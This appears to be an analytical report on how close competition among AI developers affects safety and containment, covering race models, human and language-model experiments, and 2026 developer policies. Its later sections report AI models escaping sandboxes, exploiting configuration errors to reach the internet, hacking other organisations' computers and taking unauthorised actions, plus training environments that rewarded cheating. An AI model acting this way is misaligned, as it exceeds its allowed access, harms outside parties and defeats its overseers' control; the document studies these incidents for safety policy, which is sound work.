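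Adding teams to a race usually brings the best two closer together. If capabilities are random draws between 0 and μ, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the average gap between the top two of n teams is μ/(n + 1). It falls from a third of μ with two teams to a sixth with five. When capabilities are public and e = μ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 67% to 83%.

Adding teams can still reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take large risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. With μ = 1, it rises from 56% to 72%, because even the best team is then weak enough to take large risks.

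Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms raises the risk, while Polborn's earlier model can give the opposite result. One reason is that safety uses up resources in the later model but not directly in Polborn's. Suppose a firm's chance of winning equals its share of all spending on speed, and the probability that its AI is safe equals the fraction of its budget it spends on safety. A firm gets nothing if it loses or causes a catastrophe. With n equal firms, each spends (n − 1)/(2n − 1) of its budget on speed, which is a third with two firms, two-fifths with three and four-ninths with five. Total spending on speed and the risk both grow in the same proportion, even though the pool stays the same size.

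The models can also differ in who bears the harm from cutting corners. In this example, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a firm's own safety level matters only if the firm wins. A firm with one rival wins half the time and a firm with four rivals wins a fifth of the time, so the expected loss from being careless falls as firms join. When teams in the model of Armstrong and colleagues know nobody's capability, the gain from cutting safety slightly does not fall as teams join. With e = μ = 1, teams choose a safety level of 0.5 when there are two of them but only 0.2 when there are five.

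In Polborn's model, a player that takes more risk than the others endangers everyone whether or not it wins, so adding competitors can discourage recklessness, for the reasons given earlier.

An AI that escapes during an internal test fits Polborn's assumption better, because it can do damage before its developer has won the race. An unsafe AI that becomes dangerous only after it dominates the market fits the other assumption. Containment is meant to prevent both kinds of failure, so how the number of developers affects the risk depends on the kind of failure.

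How firms use extra resources also depends on how many firms are competing. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per firm always bring advanced AI sooner. According to the Harris School of Public Policy's account of their work, extra resources can also improve safety in a market below a critical size, because firms have room to pursue both aims, but above that size they reduce it. The type of new competitor matters too, since a public project that puts safety first may encourage private firms to be more cautious.

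### A leader that lets its rival catch up

A rival catching up can even make a race safer. In the restrained equilibrium of Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm model, the follower races until it draws level with the leader. The leader may race a little further first, but then pauses to let the follower catch up. Both firms can then wait for safety research and afterwards advance only as fast as that research does.

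If the rivals are too far ahead of safety research when they meet, they race rather than pause. Pausing would mean giving up growth while still facing danger for a long time, because in this model an AI that is ahead of safety research remains a risk during a pause. That risk can fall gradually as safety research catches up.

With the illustrative values used earlier and a discount rate of 3, two level firms that start at the safety boundary and keep pace with safety research each get 0.400 per unit of initial profit. If they race endlessly, each gets 1/(2 + h), where h is the effective hazard. Racing therefore pays more than keeping pace with safety research when h is 0.3 (0.435) but less when h is 0.9 (0.345). When h is above the upper cutoff of 1, a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does.

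The size of the lead matters at h = 0.9. Let the leader begin exactly at the safety boundary, a distance G ahead of its rival, and slow to the pace of safety research until the rival draws level. If the rival then shows restraint too, the leader's payoff is

1/3 + (0.4 − 1/3)e^(−6G),

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, rather than enmity. A lead of 0.1 gives 0.370 and a lead of 0.2 gives 0.353, both better than the 0.345 from racing. A lead of 0.3 gives 0.344, so the leader would do slightly better to race than to wait immediately. With a larger lead, the leader gives up more profit and has to hold back for longer. A closer race therefore makes restraint easier here. Fudenberg and Koh did not fit these values to AI companies, so the distances do not correspond to particular numbers of months.

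Openness can also help firms hold back, which it does not do in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Their teams choose only once, so a team can use knowledge of a rival only to judge how many precautions it must drop. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see, so each can keep to the safe pace as long as the other does and race if the other speeds up. The threat of a race is weaker if a new AI stays hidden. With a constant hazard of 0.9 beyond the safety boundary and the other values unchanged, the threat deters cheating only if each advance becomes public within 0.61 units of time, where one unit is the time a firm needs at top speed to gain one unit of capability. A firm that cheats for that long builds a secret lead of about 0.30 before its rival can react.

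Patience also helps to sustain restraint, because patient firms care more about the growing danger later in the race. But fear of catastrophe might make them less patient. Tan cites research by Growiec and Prettner (2025) in which people become more impatient as existential risk rises, and so invest less in reducing it. Greater danger would then encourage restraint directly, but also make firms less willing to wait for the benefits of restraint.

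### How closeness affects containment

Rivals can see one another's releases more easily than the access that each company gives its systems internally. A developer may know that a competitor's latest model is only slightly behind its own without knowing whether that competitor isolates its unreleased systems. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, knowing how close a rival is makes a close race dangerous, and a developer cannot reward a rival's restraint without knowing about it. Close competition is therefore more likely to loosen hidden internal limits than limits that competitors can check.

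These models identify different conditions under which the same narrowing of a lead would raise or lower the danger. None of them estimates how much riskier real developers become when a rival gains a month on them, although *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calibrates a related model to quantify the separate pressures to race.

| Model | What closeness means | Closeness raises risk when | Closeness lowers risk when |
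|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | A small gap in capability | Teams know the gap and it is smaller than their enmity | It does not, if capabilities are public |
| Stafford and colleagues | A small gap in knowledge | Enmity is moderate, or the follower was too far behind to gamble | Enmity is high and the follower was already gambling |
| Roussel and colleagues, simplified | Level chances of winning | States fear losing too much to keep a pause | Level states trust each other to pause, but a follower would gamble |
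| *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* | Similar ability to produce performance | The safety tax is high | The safety tax is low |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | More firms sharing the same resources | The new firms compete for speed | The newcomer is a cautious public project |
| Fudenberg and Koh | A small lead | Little effect at low hazard, where firms race anyway | The hazard is high enough for restraint and the leader can afford to wait |

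## What do race experiments with people and language models show?

People who compete for money in a simple AI race take more risks after a rival has just taken one. It is much less certain that they take more risks when they fall behind. The evidence comes mainly from one experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), which paired people online and had each play a company racing for "technological supremacy".

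### The rules of the human experiment

In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe move took a player forward one step and an Unsafe move 1.5 steps. Each round also paid a player a small amount, in units worth two pence:

| Player's move | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

An Unsafe move was therefore faster and paid more, whatever the rival did. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so nobody could save a risky move for a known final round. The expected length of a race was nine rounds. The player who had taken the most steps won 100 units (£2), and tied players shared the prize.

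Unsafe moves carried the risk of a setback that wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. This risk rose with the player's share of Unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, for example, a player who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk. Only winners and tied players could suffer a setback.

If both players stick to one kind of move, a player can expect to earn these totals:

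| Player's moves | Rival's moves | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

At the two higher risk levels, both players do far better if neither ever plays Unsafe. But a lead of half a step wins the whole prize, so one Unsafe move wins a nine-round race against a rival who always plays Safe. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that move carries only a 10% risk of a setback and raises the player's expected payoff from 59 units to about 99.

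### How people responded to risk and to their rivals

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a person's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe play. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both risk levels.

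The researchers added the 10% group later, and its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference between the groups is not statistically significant in the analyses that account for players' backgrounds and paired players' influence on each other. The groups also differed in other ways. For example, South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group.

After the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest pattern was that players responded to their rival's last move. If the rival had just played Unsafe, the odds that a player would do the same were about 1.8 times as high (a regression coefficient of 0.607), which would raise a 50% chance of an Unsafe move to 65%. The estimate applies to players who had just played Safe themselves and were in an average position in the race.

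This looks like the matching in Polborn's model, where a stricter developer follows a looser one, but the strength of the effect is uncertain. In the preregistered type of regression, which gives each pair its own baseline, the coefficient falls to 0.282 and narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057). Influence may also run the other way, because a player who often chooses Unsafe may provoke the rival into doing the same, and the rival's Unsafe moves will then tend to come before more of the player's own. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore warn against treating the coefficients as causal effects.

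### Did falling behind make people reckless?

The study's results are mixed on whether a player's lead affected the odds of an Unsafe move, although its title suggests an effect. When both players had just played Safe, each step of lead reduced those odds by about 26% after adjusting for the player's first-round choice (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). Without this adjustment, the coefficient is −0.238 and no longer significant (p = 0.113).

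The relationship also changes direction for players who had just played Unsafe. Adding up the published coefficients gives the following estimates:

| Moves in the previous round | Change in the odds of playing Unsafe for each step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | −26% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −8% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +19% |
| Both Unsafe | +23% |

In simpler versions of the analysis, which estimate a single effect of position for all players, those who were ahead were slightly *more* likely to play Unsafe, but the estimates are not significant at the 5% level.

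The effect of a player's position is hard to study here because players get ahead by taking risks. A player needs two more Unsafe moves than the rival to get one step ahead, so leaders have already taken more risks. For the same reason, the winner of a race has always played Unsafe more often than the loser. Giving randomly chosen players a head start would separate the effect of being ahead from the habits that put players there.

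The experiment therefore gives only weak support to the theory that followers gamble to catch up. The effect appears after cautious play, depends on which adjustments the analysis includes, and is barely statistically significant. It was also found in a search that began after the original predictions had failed.

### Why the experiment is not a test of competition

Every participant had one rival and could win the same prize. The experiment cannot show that competition increased risk-taking, because it had no group that developed alone or competed for a smaller prize. People may have chosen Unsafe simply because it paid more in every round. Fernández Domingos and Han also did not vary how close the race was, since any gap between players came from their own choices.

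A setback also took away only the winner's earnings, so a player could avoid the risk by losing. If the maximum risk is 90% and the rival always plays Unsafe, a player who plays Safe once and Unsafe from then on finishes half a step behind and keeps 16.6 units on average. Playing Unsafe throughout would bring a tie, but only 6.8 units on average. In a race with a shared hazard, a developer can't avoid the risk by falling behind. People might be less careful in that situation, as Polborn's reasoning suggests, or more careful if they cared about harming others.

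The stakes were small. Participants received £2 for about 20 minutes and could earn up to £5 more, while the head of an AI company is responsible for billions of dollars and answers to investors, staff and regulators. Players also saw each other's moves after every round, but AI companies can rarely see a rival's internal limits.

The experiment's results are better evidence about how people respond to visible risk-taking than about containment, because nobody in the experiment decided how much access to give an AI. An Unsafe move also always brought the same extra speed, while a developer that connects its system to the internet may gain a great deal or almost nothing.

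### Language models playing the same game

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) repeated the two-player game with seven language models, each playing against a copy of itself. Fernández Domingos and Han also worked on this study, so it is not an independent check on their work.

The models differed widely in how often they chose Unsafe. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People averaged 56% over the same rounds.

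The models also differed in how they responded to risk. These are the shares of Unsafe moves for the five models with published figures at each level, alongside those for people from the second round on:

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
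| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 reacted even more sharply, playing Unsafe almost always at low risk and almost never at high risk. In this respect, its play was closer than people's to a simulation by Fernández Domingos and Han in which players copy the strategies that earn most. When copying is strong, Unsafe play in the simulation falls from 98% of moves to 2% as the maximum risk rises from 60% to 90%, but people showed no such fall.

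GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but it chose its moves differently. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each player's next move and measured how much the prediction relied on each piece of information. The rival's last move accounted for 48% of the weight for people, 7% for GPT-5.4-nano and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, although Claude Sonnet 5 played Unsafe far less often than people did. A similar average is therefore a poor reason to use a language model in place of human players.

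Changing the prompt's description of the company's executive from very cautious to very willing to take risks raised Unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A developer's models might therefore appear cautious or reckless in such a game because of a sentence in the prompt. People's choice among gambles, the comparable measure of their willingness to take risks, had almost no relationship with how they played.

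### Did the models understand the game?

People had to pass a comprehension test before the race, and 27 failed it. Pham and colleagues tested understanding too, but on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it was right only 22% of the time when updating the state of the race after a move, and 17% of the time when calculating an expected payoff.

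Qwen's choices also depended on details that should not matter. In one test, the researchers replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q and presented the same rules with different stories. The stories changed Qwen's behaviour when P stood for Safe, but not when Q did.

These failures show that a model can return a valid move without understanding the race. They do not establish how well the seven models understood it, and the larger ones may have done much better. Until someone tests that understanding directly, it is unclear whether the models differed in their strategies or in their mistakes.

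### Races with three to five models

Adding competitors had no steady effect in the two models that Pham and colleagues tested in larger groups:

| Model | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% Unsafe | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% Unsafe | 87% | 84% |

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of group size, because larger groups also have longer prompts and lower payoffs for playing Safe. If everyone plays Safe, each player earns 0.33 units a round in a group of three, earns nothing in a group of four, and loses 0.2 units a round in a group of five. With only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size, chance could also explain some of the variation.

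When the prompt gave the executive no personality, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, playing Unsafe 33% of the time in last place and 20% in the lead. With the most risk-seeking personalities, it played Unsafe less often in last place (50%) than in the lead (63%). Pham and colleagues suspect the same problem as in the human data, since players that often choose Unsafe tend to become leaders. Position made little difference to how often GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe.

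### Role-playing the race to advanced AI

Role-playing games lack the controls of an experiment, but they let players negotiate, deceive one another, steal research and start wars. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* played between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams usually represent the US and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. In a turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort, and it can keep these choices secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often using dice.

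Most groups had 8 to 12 players. Players included staff of AI companies, insurers and think tanks, students, and people at conferences of the effective altruism movement, which is strongly interested in AI risk. At least 39 games had some players who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. These players knew far more about the subject than the general public, but they were unusually likely to have heard the argument that races are dangerous.

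Facilitators completed a report form after only 17 of the games. For the study, three facilitators reviewed their notes, listed what they remembered and grouped their observations in a session led by a colleague who had not run the games. The findings are therefore mostly impressions of what happened "often" or "in most games", without counts.

No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI in the game because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Company teams stressed the importance of safety to governments but often neglected it in their own research until the end. Unlike in the human experiment, the danger was shared, because a single unsafe system could spoil the ending for everyone. Real executives might hesitate more, since they would have to live with the result, while the players were trying to win a game that was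 about to end.

The games also suggest ways for rivals to catch up that the simple race leaves out. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events, and could erase a lead in the final turn. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time. In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it from reaching the most advanced AI. These patterns fit the earlier concern that keeping a lead depends on the security of the leader's computers, though the designers had made hacking a central part of the game.

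Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that good outcomes almost always required coordination, and that pausing before developing the most advanced AI often prevented a catastrophe. But players agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly in only a few games, and somebody usually broke the agreement. The link between coordination and good outcomes may also partly reflect the facilitators' influence. They had designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted, and they judged the results of the players' actions. Three of them then wrote the study with the colleague who had led their discussion.

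## What have AI developers done under close competition?

Anthropic and OpenAI both have safety policies in which some precautions depend on what rivals do. In 2026, both companies gave their AI systems wide access when rivals were taking only about two months to match a leading model. Both withdrew some of that access after their systems broke into other organisations' computers, even though competition was still close. Competition may have contributed to the wide access, but mistakes, misplaced trust in sandboxes and the usefulness of the systems also explain much of it.

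### Anthropic's promise to pause

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a voluntary set of rules for preventing catastrophes, matched several dangerous capabilities to safeguards. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed stronger security than the company had, Anthropic promised that "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". ASL-3 meant protection against most thieves other than the best-equipped states. If Anthropic could not protect an existing model even with interim measures, it would delete the model's weights.

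A footnote elsewhere discussed competitors, which the passage about pausing did not mention. If a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic wrote, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because Anthropic's own addition to the risk would be small. It would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. This reasoning is close to that of the stricter developer in Polborn's model.

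Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, made the company's commitments depend much more on what rivals do. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other developers from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry recommendations alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

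An appendix contains three promises that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is about to have one | To delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their reduction of risk |
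| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic's first promise holds only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic does not define a significant lead in months. Rivals typically catch up in about two months, so it would seldom have clear evidence that nobody else was close.

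None of the promises requires a delay when a rival is close behind and has weak safeguards. In the models of Polborn and of Armstrong and colleagues, a careful developer faces the most pressure in this situation. The promise to match careful competitors is more like the restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm holds back as long as the other does. To keep this promise, Anthropic must know how careful its competitors are, and it concedes that it will often lack that information.

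The promises to delay also cover only very advanced models. Version 3.0 linked the term "highly capable" to AI that could compress two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company reported in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, so the promises seem not to have applied yet.

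In April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to make clear that it might also pause in other circumstances. Version 3.4, from July, included the words "we would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" even for cases that the appendix does not cover. Anthropic (2026) described the April change as a clarification, since it had always been free to pause. This wording gives little assurance to a rival deciding whether to hold back, because it does not commit Anthropic to pausing.

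GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes another justification for the rewrite besides competition, which is that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, since the admission would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. Two weeks before version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but acknowledged that this was increasingly difficult to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. The two reasons are hard to separate, because a developer loses more by pausing when rivals are close and is therefore more tempted to judge a borderline model safe.

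### OpenAI's clause about risky rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety rules, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI wrote in the announcement that if another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It set four conditions for doing so: it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

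OpenAI could meet the condition about overall risk in Polborn's model, where following a less cautious rival adds no risk. If the danger instead comes from each system's own flaws, following the rival does add risk, and OpenAI should not use the clause.

The promise to stay more protective could also keep companies from repeatedly loosening their safeguards in response to each other. If two companies adopt the same clause and one has looser safeguards, the stricter company may relax its own, but must keep them stricter than its rival's. The looser company then has no reason under the clause to relax further. This works only if both judge each other accurately. If each believes the other is looser than it is, both can keep relaxing while believing they are following the clause.

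Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism, including from Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI. The Decoder noted that the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had considerably shortened its safety reviews. Competitive pressure could explain the shorter reviews, but the company might also have learned to do them faster.

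OpenAI's clause allows it to relax when a rival releases something dangerous, even if OpenAI is far ahead, whereas Anthropic's promise to delay lapses when Anthropic loses its lead. Neither document would give its company a reason to relax if all rivals were demonstrably careful. OpenAI's clause covers only released systems, so it does not apply when a rival gives an unreleased model free access inside its own company.

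If OpenAI keeps its promise to announce any adjustment, the public will know when it uses the clause. In May 2026 the company still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026), but by August it was rewriting the document. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* describes only changes that tighten the company's practices: more monitoring, earlier safeguards and more computing power for studying how its systems reason. None of them suggests that OpenAI had used a rival's behaviour to justify weaker protection.

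### How much access do the companies' own agents have?

Both policies deal mainly with training and releasing models. A close race could also affect what a company allows its AI agents to do internally, where competitors and customers cannot see them.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, so the figure is rough. According to Benzinga, the company had reported in August that Claude wrote a large majority of the code Anthropic added to its products and internal systems. As described earlier, OpenAI's agents do several days of work for each day a researcher works.

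In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic recommends that developers whose AI systems have extensive access to sensitive assets make a strong argument that those systems will not commit serious sabotage. This would probably involve restricting the systems, dividing up what they can reach and monitoring them. Anthropic promises to describe its own monitoring and the remaining risk in regular reports, and says it expects to meet the recommended standard. It does not promise to keep its systems' internal access below a fixed limit.

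Even so, Anthropic tightened containment months before anyone knew about the summer's incidents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a company-wide security effort that began in early April, when staff concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Internal use of autonomous agents had outgrown its older access controls. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new product features. It set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to model weights.

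That month Anthropic also stopped changing its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models. The freeze lasted about a month. Staff had been producing these environments "faster than our systems could vet them", and some contained errors that rewarded a model for cheating. During the freeze, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after fixing them.

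Anthropic moved many people away from its products in April 2026, the same month that OpenAI released GPT-5.5. A company that always put speed first would not have done this. But much of the work they moved to also protected Anthropic's own secrets, and a model that learns to cheat is a worse product. Anthropic therefore had private reasons for caution, which Polborn's model leaves out, so its conduct is weaker evidence that a company will restrain itself when most of the benefit goes to others.

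### How the systems got out

The best-documented incidents of 2026 happened in tests and training at OpenAI and Anthropic, or in tests of their models by others. The systems did not all gain outside access in the same way:

| Incident | How the system had outside access | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Three incidents with Claude models in an outside evaluator's tests | A configuration error left the internet open | Anthropic paused outside cyber tests and asked evaluators to cut off the internet by default |
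| The UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5 | The testers deliberately allowed internet access | Anthropic said that tests needing the internet must have reliable means of stopping a run |
| OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, July | The models escaped a sealed sandbox through an unknown flaw | OpenAI halted work that involved code execution or tools with internet access, then restored some of it |
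| OpenAI's research model, September | The model used a configuration error to get limited access | OpenAI paused again and resumed training without live internet access |

In Anthropic's three incidents, the models ran without their usual protections against hacking because the evaluators wanted to measure what the models could do. The test instructions wrongly stated that Claude had no internet access. Anthropic suspects that some models explained away signs that the network was real and kept treating it as a simulation. It also blames recklessness, since the models were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

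The earliest of these incidents happened in April, and nobody at Anthropic noticed it for about three months, according to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar. The company began checking its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. Casar's office also wrote that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested the company's own systems would ever have detected the problem.

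### What the companies took away, and what they kept

OpenAI's restrictions in August stopped a good deal of research. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said that however long it took to meet the new requirements, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. On 18 November OpenAI reported that it was monitoring its models in most uses and in every internal use that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. The July incident had shown that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

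Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also halted its riskier training environments for several weeks. It moved high-risk tests into stronger sandboxes and built an automatic monitor that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. By 31 August it had restarted the tests and most of the training. Some environments stayed closed until staff could inspect them or the company could install a better monitor.

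Anthropic also extended its monitoring to most other uses of its leading models as agents inside the company, but it did not report stopping that work. Its largest restrictions therefore applied to tests and training, not to the agents that speed up its research. OpenAI went further in September, when it stopped its staff from using its best models for 11 days.

A company in a race might well protect the access that contributes most to its research and give up access it needs less. But the danger could also explain Anthropic's restrictions, since the incidents had occurred in cyber tests. Its choice would be stronger evidence of competitive pressure if research agents had caused equally serious harm and kept their access.

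### Mistakes, misplaced trust and usefulness

In Anthropic's three incidents and OpenAI's September incident, models reached the internet because of misconfiguration. Nobody chose to allow that access, so those cases do not show a developer deliberately loosening its limits to win. Competition could still have contributed if it left staff too rushed to check their work. Anthropic said that training environments were arriving faster than it could vet them, which shows that haste was a problem in that part of the company. It does not show that rivals caused the haste, and the cyber tests that failed were in an outside evaluator's environment.

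The evidence for overconfidence is clearer. Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. It later wrote in an assessment of the incidents that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. OpenAI had also trusted its sandbox before the Hugging Face break-in. A company without rivals could have made the same misjudgements, although being in a hurry gives a company less reason to question a convenient assumption.

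The UK AI Security Institute's test is the best evidence that models can be given risky access without competitive pressure. The institute is a government body with no product or competitors, yet it deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions. Safety testers have their own reason to grant access, because a test that keeps a model under tight restrictions may understate how dangerous it is. Several of the year's worst incidents began with safety tests, although developers also need such tests before they can release a model.

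Even a company with no rivals would benefit from agents that write most of its code. The agents' usefulness therefore explains why companies give them access to code and computing power, but not how quickly companies do so or how much checking they skip. Competition from a close rival should affect those two choices most.

Competition could also make AI systems more dangerous even if developers don't loosen their permissions. If a race leads a developer to produce faulty training tasks, its next model may be more likely to attempt an escape. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Neither the model it started from nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly.

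### What do the companies and their employees say?

People in the industry disagree about whether rivalry prevents caution. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). Some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees had already signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asked for greater coordination. Anthropic says that it can pace its own work by putting safety before speed when the two conflict, but that pacing across the field, which is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, requires governments and companies to act together.

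Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. According to ETV Bharat, he said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. If companies voluntarily delay dangerous models, competitive pressure is weaker than Amodei and the signatories fear. But one delay is weak evidence for that, because it does not show how long Meta would have waited if a rival had been about to overtake it.

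All of these speakers have an interest in the outcome. A company that feels forced to take risks would ask for a common rule, but so might a company near the front that wanted to keep its position. Blaming competition also makes a company's own failures look less avoidable. Zuckerberg's view suits a company that would rather decide for itself when to slow down.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is somewhat stronger evidence than a speech, because it changed the company's commitments. It shows that Anthropic expected to face pressure it might not resist. But the company wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so the document is poor evidence that competition had already loosened its containment.

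OpenAI gave different reasons for its changes in August. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reported that the company cited its systems' growing hacking abilities. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) linked the new rules to Astra nearing a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, did mention other developers, but as a reason for urgency about safety. According to Business Today, he wanted to prepare for the same kind of development outside OpenAI.

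### Why did close rivals pause?

OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their limits through pauses in the summer of 2026, so a closer race does not always lead to looser access. Each company might still have tightened its limits more, or for longer, if its rivals had been further behind.

The pauses cannot measure this weaker effect because they followed a change in how dangerous the systems appeared, not in the gap between the companies. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that race when danger is low may hold back when it is higher, even with the same lead. Anthropic and OpenAI also slowed down within weeks of each other, so each risked less than if it had paused alone. There is no sign that they agreed to do so.

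Public exposure is another possible explanation. OpenAI disclosed the break-in soon after discovering it, so it is hard to tell what the company did to address the danger from what it did to protect its reputation. The connection is more direct at Anthropic, which says that OpenAI's disclosure prompted its own investigation.

Exposure may lead a company to tighten its limits because customers and politicians are watching, or because another company's accident shows it where to look for its own. Anthropic could not have responded in April to an incident it had not noticed. The disclosure at least gave it information that would have been valuable even if the public had never learned of Anthropic's incidents. Choi and colleagues' model includes a similar benefit.

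Fear of regulation may have added to the pressure. Members of Congress questioned Anthropic about the incidents, and a company that hopes to avoid strict rules has reason to show that it can control its systems. Some rules already existed, and in May OpenAI had published a separate framework explaining how its practices fitted California's law on advanced AI and a European Union code of practice. These rules did not prevent the July break-in, and it is unclear whether the prospect of stricter ones changed what either company did afterwards.

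Anthropic's security effort in April is harder to attribute to exposure, since it came before the disclosures. The later measures are hard to attribute to any one cause, because within a few weeks the companies learned of a new danger, faced public criticism and saw a close rival slow down. Any of these could have led them to tighten access.

### How could anyone measure the effect of competition?

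The most useful evidence would be a dated record of every decision to loosen or tighten a system's access, including requests that managers refused. Loosening could mean adding an internet connection, letting the system work longer without approval or exempting it from monitoring. With that record, researchers could check whether a developer loosened its limits more often after a rival released a stronger model.

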